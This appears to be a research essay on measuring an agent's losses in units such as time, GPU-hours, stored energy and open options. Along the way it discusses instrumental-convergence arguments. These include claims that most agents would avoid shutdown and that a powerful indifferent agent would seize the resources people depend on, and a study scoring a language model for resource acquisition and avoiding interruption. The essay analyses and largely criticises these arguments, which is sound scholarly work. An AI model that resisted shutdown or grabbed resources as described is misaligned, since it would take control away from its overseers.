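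A market may have no utility function over its total holdings. Suppose a market holds 150 Apple shares and 150 Google shares. Apple enthusiasts keep three quarters of their wealth in Apple shares and a quarter in Google shares, and Google enthusiasts do the reverse. If the two groups are equally rich, one Apple share trades for one Google share. If the Apple enthusiasts end up with five sixths of the wealth, one Apple share trades for two Google shares. A utility function over the market's total holdings would imply the same exchange rate in both cases, because the totals are the same.

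In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character J, who speaks for Wentworth, argues that competition gives systems an obvious reason to stop others from pumping resources out of them, but no similarly strong reason to avoid preferences that depend on the path they took. His opponent N answers that systems with such preferences will pass up valuable things they could have had without giving anything up. Both can be right, because a system can be safe from losing its resources and still miss chances to gain more.

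### Recognizing a resource in an unfamiliar world

On Earth we can easily name money and energy as resources. Wentworth wants a program that could find the resources in a simulation of a world with strange physics, without first being told which parts of the simulation are agents. We could then use those resources to work out where the agents are and what they want.

One of his readers suggested looking for anything that an agent can trade for known resources and never prefers to have less of. This would help us extend a list of resources, but it wouldn't give us the first item. We would also need to know what the agent prefers, which is what we wanted to infer from the resources.

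Wentworth's own proposal, in *Distributed Decisions* (Wentworth, 2022), starts from how distant decisions affect one another. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know the details of station 13 on her company's assembly line in Shenzhen. But if the station starts spending an extra 10 cents per item, the cashier needs to charge customers about 10 cents more. If the line shuts down for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops will have to sell 10,000 fewer. Decisions in one place affect the other through only a few quantities, including dollars and items, and Wentworth suggests that resources are, roughly, quantities like these.

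Wentworth counts a connection of this kind as a resource only if the agents' actions control it. The walls of the shop, for example, carry information about concrete that also applies to the factory's concrete, but nobody's decisions can change that information.

Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on *Distributed Decisions*, is that the proposal builds on summaries of information that survive over long distances, whereas resources seem to be things that an agent uses up. The commenter then noticed that spending money doesn't use it up, since the seller now has it, and wondered whether knowing how to earn money might be the more basic resource. Another of Wentworth's readers had raised a similar puzzle about a person with no money or contacts who understands the world so well that any project they start is likely to succeed. Their understanding gives them power, but it is hard to say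 whether it counts as a resource.

Wentworth replied that he shared most of the commenter's confusions. He thought a resource must also satisfy some condition about who controls or owns it, and another about its amounts adding up, but he did not yet know precisely what these conditions were.

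## Whether nearly every goal gives these resources worth

Wentworth's argument depends on the premise that some resources help with nearly any goal. This premise comes from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which has drawn much criticism. Most of the critics were asking whether a very capable AI system would take resources away from people, so only some of their objections apply to using these resources to measure an agent's losses.

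### Having a resource and pursuing it

Bostrom's thesis combines two claims, that certain means are widely useful and that many agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow denies that the second claim follows from the first. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might fail.

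The claim that these resources are useful is enough to judge whether an agent has lost something. Suppose Gallow inherited a billion dollars and then lost it in a circle of trades. He would have lost something that could have helped him, even though he would never have worked to earn it. A robot that wouldn't go out of its way to get a bigger battery can still be worse off after draining the one it has.

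The weakest form of the claim is that having more of the resource leaves an agent no worse off, other things equal. As with money, showing that the agent suffered a loss also requires showing that it had some use for what it lost.

The weak form of the claim, that almost any agent is no worse off with more of a resource if it gives nothing up to get it, is nearly trivial. Gallow remarks that power gained without giving anything up is useful only in the sense that birthday candles gained that way are useful. Almost any agent can ignore spare candles, but they would be a poor unit for measuring its losses. Energy is a better unit because it is useful for far more goals. To judge a resource as a unit of loss, we therefore need to know how many goals it serves, though we can set aside whether agents would pursue it.

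The words "other things equal" also exclude some real cases. Gallow points out that a longer menu of options takes longer to think about and may make others resentful. Bostrom similarly notes that free information never makes an agent worse off in standard models, but that these models assume the agent doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see what it knows. A large stock of energy could also attract thieves, and an agent that gave some away to avoid a robbery would have gained safety in return.

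Objections to the idea that agents have reason to pursue these resources matter when the complaint is that an agent failed to gain something. An agent that finds idle computers and leaves them alone hasn't necessarily made a mistake, even though computing power is useful. Gaining control of them might take time, carry a risk or conflict with something else the agent values.

### What random desires favour

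Gallow tests the claim about pursuit by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown. He lists the ways the world might turn out, which he calls worlds, and gives each a number for how well it would satisfy her. He draws these numbers at random, under three conditions:

1. The expected number is the same for every world.
2. Numbers above and below that expectation are equally likely.
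3. Learning how much Sia likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

Gallow then specifies a decision and asks which act would give Sia the highest expected utility. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to choose either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, and utilities drawn from the same normal distribution, she is somewhat more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might bring about, and averages of many random utilities tend to fall near the middle. An act with one certain outcome is therefore more likely to rank best and also more likely to rank worst.

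Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. She also tends to favour acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Taking today's prize is best only if she likes it more than every later one, which becomes less likely as the number of prizes grows.

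He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or staying alive. Even the bias towards having more choices later can work against survival. If Sia can either stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and will face the same kind of choice again if she survives, random desires will usually lead her to play.

Gallow also describes an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. This is a good objection to the claim about pursuit, but time and fuel still matter to the agent. A needless detour would make the milk arrive later, and running out of fuel on the trip might prevent the delivery, though any fuel left over afterward would be worth nothing to the agent.

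Suppose a robot can end up at the depot with a full battery or a half-empty one, and nothing happens afterwards. These are different worlds, so random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This seems right, because the robot can never use the extra charge. The even odds therefore seem to be less of a problem for measuring loss in battery charge than they first appear.

Now suppose the robot can finish at the depot, the station or the warehouse if it has saved its charge, but must stay at the depot if it has wasted it. Gallow doesn't discuss this case, but we can apply his method by drawing the value the robot places on each outcome from the same distribution. If the robot cares only about where it finishes, wasting the charge never helps, and it hurts in the two-thirds of draws where the depot isn't its favourite place. If the robot may also care about whether it wasted the charge,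 there are four possible outcomes, each equally likely to be its favourite. In a quarter of the draws, its favourite is to have wasted the charge and stayed at the depot, so wasting the charge leaves it better off.

The difference between none and a quarter comes entirely from what the robot can have desires about. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, the agent can care about which act it performed as well as the act's outcome, and he argues that real agents face such decisions. His argument is relevant to one of the assumptions Shah listed, that the agent has no preferences about how it uses its resources.

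Gallow is right that we can't rule such preferences out. But his third condition also makes them implausibly strong, because it lets the robot's preferences about wasted charge vary as much as its preferences about where it finishes. Readers of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of his paper posted online, objected that we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly. If robots care mainly about where they finish and only slightly for or against wasting charge, the share that prefers waste falls from a quarter to about a sixth, and those robots prefer it only slightly.

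Another reader thought that comparing plans two at a time was the wrong test. In the reader's example, an agent has a million steps in which to make small changes to the world, and it can spend the first step improving its technology so that each later change can be ten times as large. Even if any two particular plans are equally likely to beat each other, nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement. Gallow replied that he didn't know what random desires would favour here, since more plans use the extra power but those plans may leave more to chance. The reader answered that the example could be set up with no chance in it and the same number of available actions either way, which would remove both sources of bias.

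The reader's test seems better suited to a unit of loss, because a resource's worth to an agent depends on how much better the agent's best plan is with the resource than without it. Two plans chosen in advance may include neither of these best plans.

### Using resources from one place in another

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which an agent can have a use for resources from a place it cares nothing about. It works as follows:

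1. The universe consists of separate regions, each in some state.
2. At each step, the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions, and it may leave some unused.
3. The resources it assigns to a region determine what it can do there. It can always do nothing, which requires no resources.
4. Its actions can change the state of the region, and can use up resources or produce new ones. Whatever remains goes back into the pool.
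5. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

The agent follows whichever plan gives it the most utility. Suppose it doesn't care about some region, but could collect resources there without reducing its overall supply. If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes collecting resources from that region. This is also true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

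Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of slots containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a slot to gain one unit of energy, but the slot is then permanently useless. It can also spend a unit to switch a slot between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may care about some regions more than others.

An agent might have two regions with four slots each, all containing 0, and care only about having 1s in the second. Its best plan is to burn the four slots in the first region and use the energy to fill the second with 1s. If it first wastes two units of energy by changing a slot to 1 and back to 0, it has only two units left. It then has to burn one of the slots it cares about, and it finishes with three 1s instead of four. An energy count correctly shows that the agent lost something, but wasting two units left it only one 1 short. If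 the second region had been full of 1s from the start, the energy would have been worth nothing to the agent.

The mathematics is simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves say, and most of the work is done by five assumptions:

- Extra resources never do harm. The agent can leave them unused, and nobody robs it for having them.
- The agent values only the final states of the regions, not how it uses its resources or what it does along the way.
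- Resources from one region work equally well in another.
- Some better outcome is out of reach without the extra resources. This makes having more of them better, and not merely no worse.
- The agent knows what its actions will do and finds the best plan.

The second assumption explains much of the disagreement with Gallow, who cites this model as an example of work that leaves out preferences about the choice itself. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such specific assumptions can't give much support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. That is a fair criticism of the general thesis, but it matters less to someone judging a particular agent, who can check whether the assumptions hold. A delivery robot with one battery and several errands left to run fits them fairly well.

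Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted the model to support a stronger conclusion, that a powerful agent indifferent to people would strip the places where they live. This also requires the resources there to be worth more to the agent than those it would use to collect them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find the alternative implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. We can see that the agent in the toy universe wasted two units of energy without settling that question.

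### How much Thorstad's critique covers

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

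Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state may want power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, because it may care at least a little about their people.

Thorstad's main conclusion is that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Using these resources to measure loss requires only a version of Goal Realization. If Thorstad paid three bank fees and ended up with the account he started with, he would be worse off, whatever his scruples about robbery. But if he turned down stolen money, an observer would have to take those scruples into account, because he would be keeping something he values more than the money.

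Some of Thorstad's criticism applies to any argument that counts possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that keeping more options open is optimal for most ways of reassigning an agent's values among the possible states. They concluded that most agents would avoid being shut down, since shutdown leaves only one state. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. Replying that the agent would value all these states about equally, however many there are, means abandoning the method of counting, for much the same reason that Gallow's readers rejected his third condition.

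Thorstad also doubts that reassigning an agent's values reveals much about the agent. He rates helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him prefer robbery, but that doesn't show he could easily have been that kind of person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible reassignments put a crime first, but he is no more likely to commit one. Likewise, even if most possible goals make energy useful, a particular agent may have been very unlikely to end up with most of those goals.

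Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and so of what makes a resource useful. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, we can call a resource useful if it raises the expected utility of the best available plan. That definition doesn't work for an agent with circular preferences, so we have to judge usefulness by a preference outside the circle, like the diner's preference for keeping the penny.

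### What "nearly any goal" means

The share of goals that a resource serves depends on how we draw the goals, and Tarsney draws them differently from Gallow. He requires that swapping the utilities of different outcomes doesn't change their probability, that no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent, so an agent can value some outcomes similarly, although we can't say in advance which ones. Even so, he thinks that treating money, energy or compute as useful for any end "involves quite a bit of idealization".

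Gallow chose the most natural distribution he could think of for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. When readers criticized his draft, he asked them which distribution he should have used instead. One reader thought the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one actual training produces. This seems right for judging existing AI systems, since we usually know something about how developers trained them.

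The goals that people train into AI systems probably differ from random ones, in some ways that make these resources more useful and in others that make them less useful. Developers want systems that write software, answer questions and run errands, all of which take computing power and time. But they also want systems that stay within a budget and stop when the job is done, and such a system may have no use for more than the job requires. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to check that it had made them. He adds that this holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and the checking uses up nothing it values, so a slight preference for stopping would be enough to end the checking.

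It is also hard to find out what goals training has produced. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) scores answers from versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved at different points in its training, looking for signs of behaviour such as acquiring resources or avoiding interruption. A high score shows that this kind of reasoning appeared in an answer, but not that the model has a corresponding goal or would behave the same way in other contexts.

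The resources an agent can use depend on its abilities as well as its goals. Bostrom accepts that extra resources may often not be worth acquiring for agents without mature technology. A program that can rent computers over the internet can use more computing power for many tasks, but it may have no way to use a tank of petrol.

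## Compute, time and energy as units of loss

Losses are harder to show in compute, time or energy than in money, and much of the reason is that these resources are harder to store. An agent can keep money it doesn't spend, but an hour passes whether or not the agent wastes it, and computing time that nobody uses is also lost. Energy can be saved, but only in a store such as a battery or fuel tank.

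### Time passes anyway

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a traveller with circular preferences among Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Suppose the rides are free and a full circuit takes three hours. Those three hours would also pass if the traveller stayed in San Francisco, so the traveller loses something by riding only if there was a better use for the time.

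We can tell whether an agent lost money by comparing what it held before and after the trades, but to tell whether it lost time, we have to compare what it had achieved by a given moment with what it could have achieved by then. A robot that circles the warehouse while it waits for a parcel due at three o'clock loses no time, though it runs down its battery. If the parcel was ready at noon, the same circling delays the delivery.

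The value of time to an agent may not add up the way minutes do. Festjens and Janiszewski, in *The Value of Time*, give the example of a taxi that reaches the airport 15 minutes early. The passenger can have a coffee in the time saved, but can't add it to 15 minutes saved in the air and arrive half an hour earlier. They credit the underlying idea to a 1995 paper by Leclerc, Schmitt and Dubé on whether time is like money. Time is less fungible than money, meaning that one unit of it is a poorer substitute for another. Leclerc and colleagues also found that people take more risks when they stand to lose money than when they stand to lose time.

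In a pilot study, Festjens and Janiszewski asked people whether they would rather save 30 minutes on one task or 10 minutes on each of three. 61% chose the single saving. For losses of time, about two thirds preferred three losses of 10 minutes to one of 30. Earlier studies had found the opposite pattern for money, where people prefer several small gains and a single large loss. Festjens and Janiszewski's explanation is that a time saving has to be long enough to fit something else into. A program working through a queue of jobs has less of this problem, because every minute it saves lets the next job start a minute sooner.

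The same observation affects the smallest losses. A minute's delay is small enough for an agent to accept, but it may be too short to harm the agent. A robot that expects to be ten minutes early for a nine o'clock ferry can waste one minute, or even ten, without harm, but an eleventh would make it miss the ferry.

The value people put on their time can also depend on how things turned out. In *Spending Time versus Spending Money*, Okada and Hoch (2003) asked 360 students to imagine that they had done four hours of data entry in exchange for a restaurant dinner or a pair of athletic shoes. Students who read that the purchase had turned out well valued the four hours at about $82 on average, compared with about $57 for those who read that it had turned out badly. People are therefore poor judges of the value of time they have just wasted. Okada and Hoch found a similar pattern when people paid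 in a made-up currency with a volatile exchange rate, which suggests that the cause is uncertainty about what a unit is worth, not anything peculiar to time.

Other findings about people favor time as a unit of loss. According to *Eliciting Prospect Theory When Consequences Are Measured in Time Units*, people's utility is closer to linear for time spent on a task than for money, so hours may measure the size of a loss better than dollars do. Using money in a test can also disturb the preferences being tested. *Money, Time, and the Stability of Consumer Preferences* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which people who had been considering money made more circular choices among products than a control group did, while considering time had no such effect. These findings don't show how an AI agent values its time, but they do show that money isn't a neutral unit even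 for people.

Time also has the advantage that nobody can hand it back. When money flows both ways, a net payment is a loss only if a dollar keeps its worth between trades. If every swap in a circle only takes time, the agent has lost something as long as it had some use for the hours. This advantage disappears when one step saves time at another, as when a robot spends ten minutes sorting its parcels so that it can drive a shorter route.

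An agent also has less control over its time than the diner has over their money. It can't store time, and anyone can use up its time by making it wait, without gaining any time themselves.

### Computing power that expires

AI programs mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), so computing power is often measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) calculates what a buyer should pay today for computing time in the future. Because computation can't be stored, this is the future price discounted for interest.

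Using up capacity that would otherwise have expired is therefore poor evidence of a loss. Suppose a company rents a GPU until midnight and its agent finishes every job by ten o'clock. If the agent then spends two hours sorting a list and scrambling it again, it uses 2 GPU-hours that would have expired anyway. The same two hours would be better evidence of a loss if they used up prepaid credit that the agent could spend on any day of the month, because that credit would still have been there in the morning. Such credit is probably a program's closest equivalent to the diner's pennies.

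A repeated calculation isn't always wasted either. A program that works out the same sum twice ends with the answer it already had, but the second calculation may have been a check for errors. As with the driver who likes long drives, we need some reason to think the agent didn't value the activity before we count it as a loss.

GPU-hours are interchangeable only for some purposes. Sixty-four chips for one hour and one chip for 64 hours are both 64 GPU-hours, but a job too big for a single chip can use only the first. The difference mattered in the spring of 2026, when, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), it was hard to find even 64 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips to rent together, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out.

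Financial exchanges have been trying to turn computing power into a standard commodity. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes the futures contracts that the exchange operator CME Group and the data company Silicon Data announced in May 2026. A futures contract fixes a price now for a later date. The announcement defined a standard compute unit as one H100 chip running for one hour on 16-bit numbers, with preset coefficients to convert the hours of other chips. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or about one chip running for a month. But the contracts pay out in cash, so a buyer can protect itself against a rise in the price of compute without being able to store compute.

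Two months earlier, *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) had argued that contracts for the chips themselves faced fundamental obstacles. New generations of hardware arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a contract due in a year might deliver something obsolete, and performance has too many dimensions to standardize easily. Settling these contracts in cash avoids the delivery problem, but an hour on one chip still isn't worth a fixed number of hours on another, because their relative value depends on the job. SemiAnalysis notes that some large models run best on the newest systems, which link many chips together, while the older H100 can still give the best value for training.

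Even on a single type of chip, workloads can use very different amounts of resources in an hour. *Agora* (2025), which proposes a new way to charge for GPUs, points out that providers sell them by time although customers use several separate resources. On the same hardware at the same hourly rate, use of a particular resource varied by up to 45 times between workloads.

The price of a GPU-hour varies with the date, the seller and the terms of the rental. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected the chip to become much cheaper to rent as newer ones arrived. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median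 advertised price was $3.53. That month the technology firm IntuitionLabs found Amazon's cloud service charging $5.97 for an hour booked and paid for in advance, and $6.88 on demand. Converting an agent's lost GPU-hours into dollars therefore requires knowing where the agent could have bought or sold them, and on what terms.

Rental prices for two newer Nvidia chips show why a fixed conversion rate can mislead. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late November prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The percentages in its title put the prices a week earlier at about $9.09 and $11.51. An agent that gave up 5 B200-hours for 4 B300-hours would have gained about 56 cents at the earlier prices and lost $4.20 at the later ones. A record that converted both into standard units at a preset rate would show the same result in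 both weeks.

The chips an AI agent runs on usually belong to somebody else, who can reassign them, so an agent given 100 GPU-hours for a task may not be able to keep the hours it doesn't use.

### Energy that can still do work

When the delivery robot drives in a circle and returns to the depot with a kilowatt-hour less in its battery, it has lost free energy, the part of energy that can do work. The kilowatt-hour has warmed the motor, the tyres, the road and the air. Total energy is conserved, so it can't be used to measure the loss, which is why Omohundro lists free energy rather than just energy among the basic resources.

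If the robot's kilowatt-hour has ended up as heat at 40°C in surroundings at 20°C, an engine could turn at most 1 − 293/313 of it, or about 6%, back into work (with temperatures in kelvin). An observer should therefore count battery charge or fuel, and treat heat in lukewarm air as mostly lost.

However, turning energy into heat is not always evidence of inconsistency, because the agent may want the heat. An agent keeping a greenhouse warm might run down its battery every night, leave everything else as it was, and lose nothing by its own values.

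Stored energy adds up better than time or computing power. Apart from a little leakage, charge that a robot saves on Monday is still available for a trip on Tuesday, and the robot can use it in very small amounts. A robot that drives up a hill for no reason can also recover part of the energy by braking on the way down, so an observer should count the net loss of charge over the trip rather than all the energy the motor used.

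More energy isn't always better. A full battery can't take any more charge, and wholesale electricity prices sometimes fall below zero because power stations produce more than buyers want. The value of energy also depends on where it is. A robot stranded ten kilometres from its depot can't use a charged battery there, so it might reasonably give up two kilowatt-hours at the depot for one where it stands.

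A robot that carries its own battery controls its energy about as much as the diner controls a purse, but a program in a data centre has almost no control over its energy, because its operator supplies the power and pays for it. So stored energy seems the best substitute for money when judging a robot, and prepaid computing credit when judging a program. Time works best for an agent with a deadline or a queue of jobs. The table shows how well each of the three resources meets the conditions that pennies nearly always meet.

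| Condition | Time | Compute | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts add up | On the clock, but short savings may be too short to use | For similar chips, if the job can use them separately or they are free together | Yes, in a battery or tank, with some leakage |
| More is better | If the agent has something else to do | If there is a job to run before the capacity expires | Usually, but not with a full battery or negative prices |
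| Only the amount left matters | Not if the agent values how it spends the time | Not if it wants the calculation, for example as a check | Not if it wants the heat or the movement |
| Payments can be small enough | Yes, though a very short delay may cost nothing | Yes for small jobs; large ones need many chips at once | Yes |
| A unit keeps its worth between trades | Depends on deadlines and on what else the agent could do | Depends on the chip, the seller and the date | Depends on the place and the hour |
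| The agent controls its holding | Partly; others can make it wait | Seldom, unless it has its own credit or chips | Yes if it carries a battery; seldom in a data centre |

### Keeping accounts in two resources

Most agents use several resources at once, and we may not know how much of one they would give for another. Yudkowsky's fruit trader shows what we can still work out. Replace the apples with GPU-hours of prepaid credit, good for any day this month, and the oranges with kilowatt-hours (kWh) in the agent's own battery. The agent starts with 8 GPU-hours and 1 kWh, and makes three trades:

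1. It gives 8 GPU-hours for 2 kWh, which leaves it with 0 GPU-hours and 3 kWh.
2. It gives 1 kWh for 2 GPU-hours, which leaves it with 2 GPU-hours and 2 kWh.
3. It gives 1 kWh for 3 GPU-hours, which leaves it with 5 GPU-hours and 1 kWh.

The agent has as much energy as it started with and 3 fewer GPU-hours. Any agent that values GPU-hours at all would have done better to refuse all three trades, whatever a kilowatt-hour is worth to it.

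Now suppose the agent stops after the second trade, with 2 GPU-hours and 2 kWh. It has lost 6 GPU-hours and gained 1 kWh. Whether it came out ahead or behind depends on whether 1 kWh is worth more or less to it than 6 GPU-hours, and we can't judge the outcome without knowing that.

We don't always need an exact exchange rate to show that an agent lost. If an agent gives up 6 GPU-hours for a kilowatt-hour that is worth between 1 and 4 GPU-hours to it, it has lost the equivalent of 2 to 5 GPU-hours. Market prices can supply such a limit. At the October transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, 6 GPU-hours cost $16.44, far more than a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs almost anywhere. The trade was therefore a bad one for an agent that could have bought electricity at an ordinary price, but it might be worthwhile for a robot with a flat battery and no socket within reach.

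The trades also give evidence about the agent's rate. Let v be the worth of a kilowatt-hour, measured in GPU-hours. The first trade makes sense only if 2v is at least 8, so v must be at least 4. The second makes sense only if v is at most 2, so no constant value fits both. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, an efficient system divides a resource among its parts so that a little more would do equal good in each. If an extra GPU-hour would do more good in one part than in another, the system would gain by moving some there. A system that followed this principle for both resources would have a single rate between them at any one time, and wouldn't buy kilowatt-hours for 4 GPU-hours each and then sell one for 2.

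These inconsistent rates leave the agent open to a loss even if it stops at 2 GPU-hours and 2 kWh. A trader who could repeat the second offer would bring it to 4 GPU-hours and 1 kWh, which is half the GPU-hours it began with and no more energy. For any list of trades, either we can find positive values for the resources that make every trade acceptable, or repeating the trades in some proportion would leave the agent with less of at least one resource and no more of any other. Yudkowsky gives the example of somebody who will swap 4 strawberries for a plum but won't swap 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple. Those choices are consistent if a strawberry is worth 0.1 apples, a plum 0.5 and an orange 2.

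However, the agent may have had a good reason to end with 2 GPU-hours and 2 kWh. Suppose it needs 2 GPU-hours to plan a delivery and 2 kWh to drive it, and it started with too little energy. Accepting only the first offer would have left it with 3 kWh and no GPU-hours, and accepting only the second would have left it with 10 GPU-hours and no energy. If it couldn't split the offers, it had to make both trades to do the job. The second kilowatt-hour was worth a great deal to it, and the third was worth nothing. The search for a constant v assumes that the value of a kilowatt-hour doesn't change like this.

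We can again criticize the agent if it could have split the first offer. It could have traded 4 GPU-hours for 1 kWh and finished with 4 GPU-hours and 2 kWh, enough for the delivery with 2 GPU-hours to spare. So the verdict depends on which offers were available as well as which ones the agent took.

Whether a trade counts as a loss also depends on how finely we divide resources. An agent with nothing to run tonight is better off swapping eight GPU-hours that expire tonight for five it can use next week, but a simple count of GPU-hours would call this a loss. We could avoid that by treating every chip, place and hour as a separate resource, but then we could hardly ever judge whether a trade was a loss, because almost every trade gives up something on such a list for something else on it. It seems best to separate resources only where we have some reason to think the agent would care about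 the difference.

We should also avoid counting the same loss twice. The price of a rented GPU-hour normally includes the electricity. An H100 at full power uses about 0.7 kWh in an hour, so if a program wastes 10 rented hours on one, adding about 7 kWh to its losses would overstate them.

### When something is missing from the list

The verdict against the agent that ended with 5 GPU-hours and 1 kWh holds only if it gained nothing else. Suppose the seller in the third trade offered 3 GPU-hours on machines with unusually fast connections between the chips, and the agent needed those connections for its next job. An observer who counts only GPU-hours and kilowatt-hours will see a loss of 3 GPU-hours, but the agent gave them up to get faster connections. *Agora* found that a single hourly rate can cover very different patterns of use, so this kind of mistake is quite likely with computing power.

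Leaving a resource off the list can also hide a loss. An agent might swap one file for another and back again a hundred times without using any GPU-hours or battery charge. If each swap takes a minute and there is work waiting, the agent has lost more than an hour and a half, but this loss won't be counted unless time is on the list. Omohundro's list of basic resources consists of space, time, free energy and matter. It covers many physical resources but doesn't separately include information, other people's trust or permission to use a building, all of which an agent can trade away.

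If an agent gains one resource and loses another, we can't judge whether it lost overall, and adding more resources to the list won't change that. But an added resource can overturn an apparent loss by revealing a gain the agent got in exchange. It can also reveal a loss when every resource already on the list stayed the same. A longer list therefore makes us more careful about accusing an agent of waste and less likely to overlook unusual kinds of waste.

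But if we can count anything as a benefit, we can excuse every loss by supposing that the agent gained something we can't see. The same problem arises with an agent that trades in circles, because it might like doing so. One way to limit the problem is to repeat the offer without the suspected benefit. If the trader accepts the same 3 GPU-hours just as readily on machines without fast connections, the connections don't explain why it traded. The test isn't conclusive, because the agent might have had another reason, but each explanation we rule out makes a real loss more likely.

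### When checking costs more than it saves

Finding an inconsistency uses computing power, time and energy, the same resources the agent is trying to save. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to remove its irrationalities only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. Suppose an audit of an agent's trading rules would use 5 GPU-hours and prevent a mistake that wastes 2. An agent that runs the audit uses 3 more GPU-hours than one that accepts the mistake.

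The answer changes if the mistake keeps happening. If it wastes 2 GPU-hours every week, the audit will have saved at least as much compute as it used by the third week. Omohundro makes a similar point about efficiency improvements, which use resources once and benefit a system for the rest of its existence. The mistake is more likely to recur if an opponent has noticed it, so an agent that trades with strangers every day has more reason to check its rules than one that trades once a year.

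The agent also has to decide whether to run the audit before it knows what the audit will find. If the chance of finding a mistake is one in four, an audit that uses 5 GPU-hours has to save more than 20 when it succeeds. The audit may also use one resource and save another. Using 5 GPU-hours to save 2 kWh is worthwhile only if a kilowatt-hour is worth more than 2.5 GPU-hours to the agent, so the agent again needs the missing exchange rate. It may give up very little, though, if it can run the audit overnight on chips that would otherwise be idle.

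A small loss doesn't necessarily show that an agent was exploited, because avoiding the loss might have taken more compute than the agent lost. Suppose the agent ends up 2 GPU-hours short, and an observer can see in hindsight a better set of trades. If the agent would have needed 5 GPU-hours to find those trades, it was better off not looking for them. *E. coli* deserved a similar allowance because it didn't know where the sugar was. The allowance no longer applies if someone tells the agent about the mistake for free and it keeps trading as before.

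Yudkowsky says that in complicated problems it takes too much computation to consider all the possibilities, as it did with the supermarket data. He adds that if a powerful machine is going in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, human observers won't notice the circles either. That may be true of inconsistencies spread across thousands of complicated plans. It is less convincing for a record of resources, because anyone can subtract 5 GPU-hours from 8, even if the loss was hard for the trader to foresee.

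## The worth of open options as a unit of loss

Any list of resources can leave something out, but every resource is useful to an agent because of what the agent can bring about with it. Instead of listing resources, we could therefore look directly at the agent's option set, which is the set of all outcomes, or probability mixtures of outcomes, that the agent can still bring about.

Measuring loss by the worth of open options settles some cases that are hard to judge by counting resources. GPU-hours that will expire unused add nothing to an agent's option set. A robot that trades away its only map still has a full battery, but it is less likely to reach its destination. Tarsney points out that free information never shrinks the option set, because the agent can always ignore it.

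Tarsney equates an agent's power with the range of its option set. He wanted to predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, but his proofs compare how well an agent can do with different option sets, which is what we need to judge a loss. In his model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events in between, and ends at one of at least three outcomes. Each plan determines the probability of each outcome. The agent can also choose between two plans at random, with any odds, so it can achieve any blend of their probabilities. It picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

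### A smaller option set strictly inside a larger one

Suppose a robot cares only about whether it finishes at the depot, the station or the warehouse. Whichever one it heads for, it arrives there with probability 0.90 and at each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then accepts a series of equipment swaps that leave it with a worse sensor, which lowers the 0.90 to 0.80 and raises each 0.05 to 0.10.

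The swaps raised the lowest probability that the robot can give each place from 0.05 to 0.10. Before the swaps, the robot could produce every mixture it can produce now, and from any of them it could also have shifted a little more probability from any place to any other. Tarsney calls this relation interiority, because the new option set lies inside the old one without touching its edge.

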